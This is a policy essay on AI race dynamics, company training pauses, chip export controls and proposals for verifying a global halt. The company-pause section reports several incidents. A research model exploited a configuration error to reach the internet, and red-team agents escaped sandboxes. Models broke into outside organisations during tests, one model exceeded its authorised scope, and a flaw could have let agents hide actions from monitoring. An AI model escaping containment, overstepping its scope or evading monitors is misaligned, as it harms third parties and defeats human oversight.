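Others think China is determined to race but lacks the means to keep up. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is uninterested in AGI or unaware of its risks. He says that it has fallen behind because it lacks computing power, a shortage that the heads of its leading laboratories openly complain about, and that Mythos impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Several Chinese companies share their American rivals' ambitions. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, has named AGI as his goal, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, called for attention to *tongyong* AI, a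 phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI.

These readings are hard to tell apart because a government that puts applications first and one that cannot build the largest models would both put most of their effort into applications. Company founders' hopes do not settle the matter, since a founder may want AGI even if the state has no programme to build it. A better test is what China does when it can get more computing power. Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few of the best American chips they are allowed to import. This is some evidence against a desperate race, but he attributes it to China's wish to build its own chip industry, and a country racing patiently might make the same choice.

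Sheehan describes people in Washington who are so sure AGI will transform the world that no amount of this evidence will convince them China is not pursuing it. They wonder whether its focus on applications is a "fake out" for a programme hidden in the mountains. Nobody can prove that no such programme exists, but frontier models need very large data centres, which are hard to hide. And if people treat the lack of evidence as a sign of secrecy, their belief cannot be tested.

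The race objection could hold even if China is not aiming at superintelligence. It requires only that China would carry on and reach the same dangerous capabilities soon enough to make an American halt pointless, which a close follower could do. The Carnegie Endowment expected Chinese models to match Mythos soon, which suggests that China is close, at least in finding software flaws.

However, a country that is behind in AI may depend on the leader. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one to reproduce much of its performance cheaply. It did not accuse the Chinese government of approving this. If the accusation is right, American progress speeds up Chinese progress. If American developers halted, Chinese developers could still catch up with the last American models, but they would then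 have to make every further advance themselves. People who raise the race objection usually assume that the rival's speed is fixed, which is probably wrong in this case.

### Whether talk of a race helped to create one

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has criticised the race narrative for longer than most. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), he and the philosopher Stephen Cave warned that the language of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing yet, by encouraging developers to neglect safety, making cooperation harder and raising the risk of conflict. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued that there was little evidence that China was making an all-out effort to reach superintelligence and gain permanent dominance. He said that people in American industry and politics had presented such a race as a fact and used it to argue against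 regulation. Their claim might also become self-fulfilling, because China would have good reason to race if it believed that the United States was trying to dominate it.

The Manhattan Project is a well-known case of a race against a rival that was barely competing. It began because scientists feared a German atomic bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the project continued without that threat. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left on grounds of conscience.

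Events since 2017 fit Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument fairly well. Each government could cite the other's last move as the reason for its own. American officials cited China's plan when they called for an effort to stay ahead, and then restricted chip exports. Chinese officials took those restrictions as an attempt to hold their country back, and raised them at Geneva when the Americans wanted to discuss safety. Asia Times (2026) reported a consensus among Chinese commentators that further restrictions would push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient.

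The main reply is that the competition is real whatever people call it. In 2017, China announced that it intended to lead in AI, before most American politicians were talking about an AI race. AI has obvious commercial and military uses, so two great powers that distrust each other would probably have competed over it anyway. Remler's account also suggests that China's apparent restraint comes from a shortage of chips. If so, Americans who relaxed would be relying on a shortage that may not last. American companies also compete fiercely with one another, and would continue to do so without Chinese competition.

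This reply is convincing about competition in general, but less so about the winner-takes-all race that, according to Mehta, American policymakers have in mind. Neither the 2017 plan nor ordinary commercial pressures imply such a race. Some rivalry over AI was therefore close to inevitable, but the belief in a single winner looks much more like a choice, and that belief is the biggest obstacle to agreement. Nobody can know how much difference calmer language would have made since 2017.

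### What rivalry has and has not ruled out

The two governments reached the nuclear understanding and set up the incident channel while each was trying to get ahead of the other, so the general claim that rivals will not cooperate on AI is false. But almost no one who opposed relinquishment argued that governments would refuse to talk. Joy's critics, and later McGinnis, said that countries would not give up the technology, and nothing in the record so far contradicts them.

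The three agreements have required little of either country, and both could honour them all while still training the largest models they can afford. The nuclear understanding leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons with leaders, who already wanted to keep it. The incident channel requires a warning after something has gone wrong. The reported agreement on military decisions would restrict how armed forces use AI, which could matter a great deal in a crisis, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

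Xi's calls for coordination do not show that China would accept a limit on development. A country that is behind has little to lose by proposing common rules, because they would bind the country ahead first. Remler's former colleagues in Washington have long worried about this. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing says it is behind and wins larger concessions, as some Americans now believe it did when it joined the World Trade Organization. In 2024 Chinese officials suspected the Americans of using safety to preserve their lead, and by 2026 Americans had reason to suspect the Chinese of using it to catch up. Both suspicions are reasonable, and a limit that let both countries reach the same fixed level might address them better than one that froze each where it stood.

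Neither government has tested the other's willingness to stop. The United States has never offered to hold back its companies if China did the same, and Xi has not named a kind of AI that China would forgo. Their failure to agree on a halt is therefore weak evidence of how either would respond to an offer with a defined limit and a way to check compliance.

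## Company conduct: pauses, delays and withdrawn pledges

Neither government has tried to hold back its AI industry, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work while competitors continued. If the race objection holds among companies, a developer that stops should soon lose its place to one that does not. Both companies lost time, and OpenAI complained about what it lost by pausing, but there is no sign that either fell far behind. However, the pauses were short, and each company chose what to stop and when to resume.

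### The 2023 letter and Anthropic's pledge

In March 2023 thousands of people, including Elon Musk and many AI researchers, signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. They asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. No leading laboratory did so, and that July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

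No company stopped after the letter, so there is no evidence of what would have happened to one that did. Companies also had a reason to refuse besides competition. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But he wrote this three years later, so it is weak evidence of the companies' motives at the time.

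Anthropic's withdrawal of its own pledge is better evidence for the race objection. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, the company promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This matches several of the models described above, in which only a developer with a comfortable lead has reason to slow down alone. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the sceptical technology blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic had by June pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same.

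### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's first pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI also cited early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the company's highest danger level for hacking skills. Immediately after the break-in, it stopped running frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Smaller training runs continued throughout, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

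OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research. It also estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Competitors kept releasing models. 9to5Mac reported that Musk's company released Grok 4.6 on 12 August and that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, so the pause had not stopped it from competing, though it may have delayed later models.

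The second pause was broader and shorter. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so the pause started about five days before OpenAI announced it on 25 September. These dates suggest that the configuration error was the cause. Hours before the announcement, OpenAI had disclosed that it was investigating how its agents had behaved on US government websites over the summer, so some reports, including Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, presented those incidents as the cause.

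During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped and reached the live internet, and the company made repairs before it resumed training. It disclosed the restart only on 23 October, three weeks after it happened (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had described weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. They had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

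Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, in the middle of this pause. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to Amodei. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. OpenAI expects to need more pauses.

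In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, attributes the decision to worse results in safety tests. Reuters added that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Giving up a planned product was a real sacrifice, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to do it, since few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions. A company that withholds a model can also keep using it internally.

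### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic held back Mythos, the model that alarmed both governments, from February to June. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. Anthropic's written policy was a poor guide to its conduct, since it withdrew its pledge to pause in February, the same month it began withholding its best model.

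In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. On 31 August it reported that it had halted external tests of hacking skills and paused riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It released Fable 5.1 the next day.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of data. This delay, the company's latest, did not follow an incident. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic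 Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from building capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. Smaller research projects continue, which will make up some of the lost time.

Anthropic has also suspended general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable successors. Amodei, its chief executive, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to investors and competition. If that is right, fear of its rivals shortened Anthropic's delay to about a fifth of what Amodei recommends, but did not prevent the delay altogether.

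### How long a company can stop

Amodei gives figures that help show when the race objection begins to apply. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week pause would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American competitor, but only 12% to 23% of a lead of six to twelve months over Chinese models.

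On these figures, a company that stopped alone for six months would probably lose its lead over other American companies. If all the American companies stopped together, none would fall behind another, and Chinese developers would need six to twelve months to catch up. They might need longer if, as the White House alleges, they advance partly by copying American models. It therefore seems that the American companies could stop together for a few months and keep their lead even if China refused to take part, but would lose it if they stopped for several years without China.

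Neither company has yet stopped training for longer than its lead over its nearest rival, so nobody has seen what a company does when a competitor catches up during a pause. The temptation to restart would probably be much stronger then. Unlike a lasting halt, these pauses were also meant to be temporary. OpenAI stopped to repair the systems in which it trains models, and Anthropic stopped to make its next model more secure. Most of the pauses also followed an accident or an alarming test, whereas a halt meant to last for years would have to continue through long periods in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic's November delay is some evidence that a company can act without a fresh accident, although Amodei had been citing the Hugging Face break-in since September.

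### Asking for limits on everyone

Amodei's position changed a lot during 2026. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian states would carry on. By September he was arguing that companies must slow down, even though competition had not eased. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. This change fits the stag hunt described above.

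Amodei still rejects a halt, which in November he called "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that Amodei never says whether he would want an indefinite pause if it bound everyone. If he would not, he is in Deadlock, like More, and would carry on even if his rivals stopped. His other reasons for rejecting a halt, that AI will bring great benefits and that people can build it safely, suggest he might.

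Many employees had called for pacing before he did. By 28 July, 1,134 employees of frontier companies had signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier", 867 of them by name, according to the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). This counts against the fear that AI researchers would turn on anyone who urged restraint. But almost a quarter signed anonymously, perhaps because they were less sure that other researchers would tolerate it.

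In September Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed only to the first, which does not require it to slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. thezvi says the evaluators have since received less access than the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

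Antitrust law may prevent companies from stopping together even when they want to, an obstacle to the second step that the critics of the 2000s did not mention. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains that competitors that agree to limit what they produce may be breaking this law, so Amodei wants governments to provide limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and none of its measures requires a company to slow down.

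OpenAI went further in November, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a ceiling for capability and stay below it until they can monitor their models better. Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, set partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is an awkward basis for a rule, because laboratories test on different data and a model can improve after pretraining without its score changing. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman name no one to check compliance and no penalty for a breach. Amodei instead wants a law that would let public agencies or licensed evaluators block a model's training or release.

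### Whether a slowdown serves the companies that ask for it

Some critics think the leading companies want rules to protect themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that only the largest developers can afford the lawyers such rules would require, so they would write the rules and shut out newcomers. Tech Trenches is suspicious of the timing of Anthropic's training delay announcement. Amodei announced the delay eleven days after the company listed its shares on 19 November. Part of the announcement was not new, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus. Its newest products had gone on sale ten days before the listing.

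The prospectus also supports the other side. In it, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. Because a false statement would have carried legal risk, Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did move something. Rules that apply only to frontier models would also bind the leading companies first, but would not necessarily weaken them. Amodei says openly that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

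That remark justifies some suspicion, but it also explains why an agreement might hold, since companies are more likely to keep a limit that does not make them lose their position. DuPont backed the limits on CFCs for a similar reason. But scientists could check those limits by measuring the air. Outsiders cannot check how long Anthropic has waited to start its next training run, because nobody outside the company saw the original start date.

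## Trade records: what chip export controls have and have not stopped

AI chips are physical goods that customs officers can count, whereas nobody outside an AI company can see its training schedule. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls, which are government rules that ban or license the sale of listed goods to certain countries or buyers, to keep the most advanced of these chips out of China. This is the largest attempt so far to restrict an input to AI. China has since received only about a tenth of the world's new AI computing power despite extensive smuggling, probably in large part because of the controls. Chinese companies have still built capable models, and the controls have not limited American ones.

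### Why governments can control advanced chips

Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialised chips working in parallel. Very few companies can supply them, so a government has several places to intervene:

1. A handful of companies design the chips. Nvidia is by far the largest, and its main competitors outside China are also American.
2. These companies hire others to make their designs. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost all of the most advanced ones.
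3. Factories print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that do this, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China.
4. Each chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of it.
5. The finished chips go into heavy, expensive servers. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by a research institute, work out at roughly $31,000 per chip in one large shipment, so 100,000 chips would cost about $3 billion.

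Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The rule applies to chips made in Taiwan because the leading factories all depend on American equipment or software. The United States still needs its allies' cooperation, because it does not make the ultraviolet machines and needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict their companies' equipment sales.

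### How the rules grew, 2022–2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, says the rules of 7 October 2022 restricted China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips critical for military advantage. Whether a chip was restricted depended partly on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia therefore slowed this data exchange and sold China chips that were otherwise almost as powerful as the restricted ones.

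A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new test was performance density, meaning computing power relative to a chip's size, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. BIS also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers were using firms elsewhere to get round the rules. From November 2023, companies headquartered in China needed a licence wherever they took delivery, a rule BIS had to restate in May 2026 (Tolomia, 2026).

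In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) targeted chip manufacturing. The new controls covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software, and high-bandwidth memory. BIS also added 140 entries to its trade blacklist, the Entity List (RCR Wireless, *US further limits China's chip advancements*, 2024).

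The broadest rule came a week before President Biden left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) introduced the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, anywhere in the world. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies that could still buy chips without a licence, while many other countries faced a cap. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

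The Trump administration changed direction several times on chip sales to China. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the earlier controls, and China probably bought about 1.5 million of them before April 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. That month the administration began requiring a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. It allowed them again in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. Dagens Næringsliv's *Nvidia-sjefen erstatter Musk som Kinas brobygger til USA* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to make its developers dependent on American technology. China then restricted H20 imports.

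In December 2025 Trump said he would permit sales of a much stronger chip, the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse such licences, but would now judge each application individually. An American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and exports of a product to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. The Institute for Progress's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that this could permit up to a million chips.

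The rule of 16 November 2026 dealt with rented computing. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. That is far fewer than a frontier training run needs.

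The rule also applies to existing chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements. The rule took effect on 19 November and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. However, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier asked Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to act alone. A company could use that history to challenge the rule in court.

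### How many chips got through

Researchers estimate how many chips have been smuggled using evidence from court cases, customs data and the grey market. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 H100s into China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch reached this figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had left the legal supply chain. It reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. Its central guess was that investigators detect 25% of smuggling (range 10% to 80%), which gave 530,000. Second, it multiplied the estimated number of grey-market sellers in China by how much each sold, and got about 700,000. The two results are close, but they may be based partly on the same chips.

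The table gives Epoch's comparison with two earlier estimates, in H100-equivalents with 90% ranges. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, studied only 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended CNAS's work to 2025.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| Zakaria | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
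| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zakaria built on the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method. Two cases also make up almost nine-tenths of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's list of alleged diversions, and no court has ruled on either.

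In the larger case, CNN's *Lies, spies and sex are just one part of the Nvidia story* reports that American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 over $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro Computer, a Californian manufacturer. Epoch notes that the indictment explicitly claims only that $510 million worth reached China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. If the missing chips turned out to be outside China, the documented total would fall by almost two-fifths.

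Customs data also suggest that restricted chips have been reaching China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' records of the same trade often differ, but rarely by a factor of six. The research organisation C4ADS (2026), which used Chinese government records as well as trade data, concluded that restricted chips were probably reaching users in China.

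Even the high smuggling estimates leave China with a small share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch's figures imply that at the end of 2025 China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, or 5% to 6% of some 22 million worldwide. Adding the central estimate of smuggled chips raises its share to 8% or 9%, and the top of the range raises it to about 13%. Epoch reports that smuggled chips may resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Buyers would not pay that premium if they could easily get the chips legally, so the controls seem to have made chips scarce in China without making them unobtainable.

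All this happened under fairly weak policing. CNAS (2025) found that the enforcement budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had fallen in real terms even after the bureau's duties grew in 2022. BIS can still punish large companies. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for illegally exporting chipmaking equipment. A larger staff might have caught more smugglers, though nobody knows how many more.

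### How far the controls explain China's shortage

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI. Epoch expects Huawei, the leading Chinese producer, to make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre in the United States.

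Huang drew the opposite conclusion in May 2025, calling the controls a failure. In Trend's *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu* he says that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years, and that the ban had led China to invest aggressively in its own suppliers. He had an obvious interest in ending the controls, but the effect he describes is plausible. However, Huawei could win half the Chinese market while China's total supply of chips remained small. The controls may still strengthen Chinese chipmakers in the long run, which would make a future limit on chips harder to enforce.

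Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, one of the Chinese developers who complain about the shortage, told an interviewer in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been. Moonshot, another leading developer, paused new subscriptions as it neared the limit of its servers, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. American companies sometimes run short of capacity too, so the pause alone does not show that the controls were responsible.

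Other causes have contributed to the gap. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. The Chinese firms would therefore probably have bought fewer chips than their American rivals even without export controls. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that Chinese companies were short of capital as well as computing power.

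The Chinese government has also restricted chip imports. Tehran Times' *Jensen Huang’s exit leaves a much bigger story unexplained* cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026 because the government had not approved large shipments to the mainland. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so the 600,000 would provide nearly as much computing power as smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025, on Epoch's central estimate. The American controls may have encouraged this policy by making Nvidia look like an unreliable supplier, but by 2026 the Chinese government was responsible for part of the shortage.

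### What the controls failed to stop

Export controls can create a large gap in hardware without creating an equally large gap in what the models can do. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls access to chips the most important ingredient in developing AI, but Amodei thinks models from China, which has a tenth of the world's supply, are rarely more than a year behind American ones. DeepSeek surprised the industry in early 2025 with models that cost a fraction of what its American competitors had spent. Better methods and the alleged copying of American models probably explain part of this.

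In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh relays a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars Nvidia from selling to China. If he is right, the controls failed to keep the chips from the companies that mattered most, but the best Chinese developers still depend on American chips, so tighter enforcement could slow them down.

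Chinese companies could legally use such chips by renting them abroad. Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that rented computing could make up a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, an analyst described ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle and Google. The American government took another 22 months to restrict the practice, and its rule still exempts computing that companies use only for commercial recommendation systems.

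Officials also disagreed about how strictly to apply the rules. Bessent said that his Treasury Department, the State and Defense departments and the US trade representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, but that the Commerce Department had not acted. Fakti.bg's *The Nvidia Scandal Shakes the Trump Administration* cites an Axios report that Trump had approved action at least three times against companies suspected of diverting chips. The delay came after officials had identified a suspect, though Commerce may have had grounds for caution, since Megaspeed denies the allegations and an investigation in Singapore is still open.

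When BIS finally issued the November rule, it named the Treasury and the National Security Council as the authors. According to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*, Trump said that one side in the dispute wanted friendship with China and the other wanted "a blowup", and that he found both views acceptable. China can also retaliate against the controls. It supplies minerals that American industry needs, and its suspension of a ban on exporting some of them was due to expire that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

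### Policing a rival and policing oneself

Today's frontier models depend on hardware that inspectors can find, so the assumption behind the enforcement objection, that dangerous AI would need nothing of the kind, no longer holds for them. The United States kept most of the world's advanced chips out of China with a small enforcement budget and no help from the Chinese authorities. Epoch AI points out that selling restricted chips is not illegal inside China. If both governments wanted to enforce a limit, smugglers would have to evade the authorities in both countries.

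How much leakage matters depends on the purpose of the limit. Epoch's central estimate is that smuggled chips provide about as much computing power as Musk's company xAI owned at the end of 2025. A leak of that size could be tolerable if the aim is to slow AI development, but not if a single breach would defeat the limit. Anyone who wanted to train a frontier model would still have to gather the scattered chips into data centres with large power supplies.

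The controls give less reason to think that a limit would last. BIS took a year to correct its first test for chips and more than four years to deal with rented computing, and the administration itself relaxed some of the rules. Most of these failures came from commercial pressure, diplomacy and disagreement among officials. Joy's critics wrote more about the difficulty of catching violators than about governments that know of a gap and leave it open.

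No government has yet applied such a limit to its own companies. To sell an H200 to China, an exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order. Sales to China are capped at half of American sales, so China's allowance grows whenever American companies buy more. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI. The controls have changed who gets the chips, but there is little sign that they have slowed this growth.

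A limit on everyone would also cost far more. Customers headquartered in China accounted for about 8% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). Nvidia lobbied hard for the Chinese market, and Washington relaxed its rules twice between July 2025 and January 2026. A general limit on advanced chips would also threaten the other 92% of Nvidia's revenue.

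## Technical proposals: from denying chips to a rival to verifying a general halt

An export control lets one government decide who may buy chips. A moratorium would also bind that government, and its rivals would want proof that it was complying. The United States has never had to show China what American companies do with their own chips. Under a moratorium, Chinese inspectors would need a way to check data centres in Texas, and American inspectors a way to check those in Inner Mongolia.

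A general halt therefore needs several things that export controls do not. Governments would have to define the banned activity, whereas export controls only list goods. They would need a register of chips, including the millions already in American data centres, and inspectors who can tell what those chips are doing. Penalties would have to deter governments as well as smugglers. Governments would also need a rule for research, because better methods let people do more with the chips they already have.

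Joy supplied none of these details in 2000, and detailed drafts were still rare when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* appeared in 2023. By 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten could compare eight detailed proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*. Only four specify a limit on training compute, and those limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. They differ by up to a thousandfold because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs.

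### The MIRI draft

The lowest of those limits comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They belong to the technical governance team at MIRI, which in 2010, under its old name, had called a restrictive treaty difficult to enforce. Their agreement would last until researchers could build superintelligence safely, perhaps for decades, and people could keep using existing models in the meantime. It sorts training runs by size:

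- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must hand over its code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- For models that existed before the agreement, further training above 10²³ FLOP is illegal.

The ban's limit on training compute is lower than what some existing models used. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. The team chose a low figure partly because it expected training methods to improve before any treaty took effect. It would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

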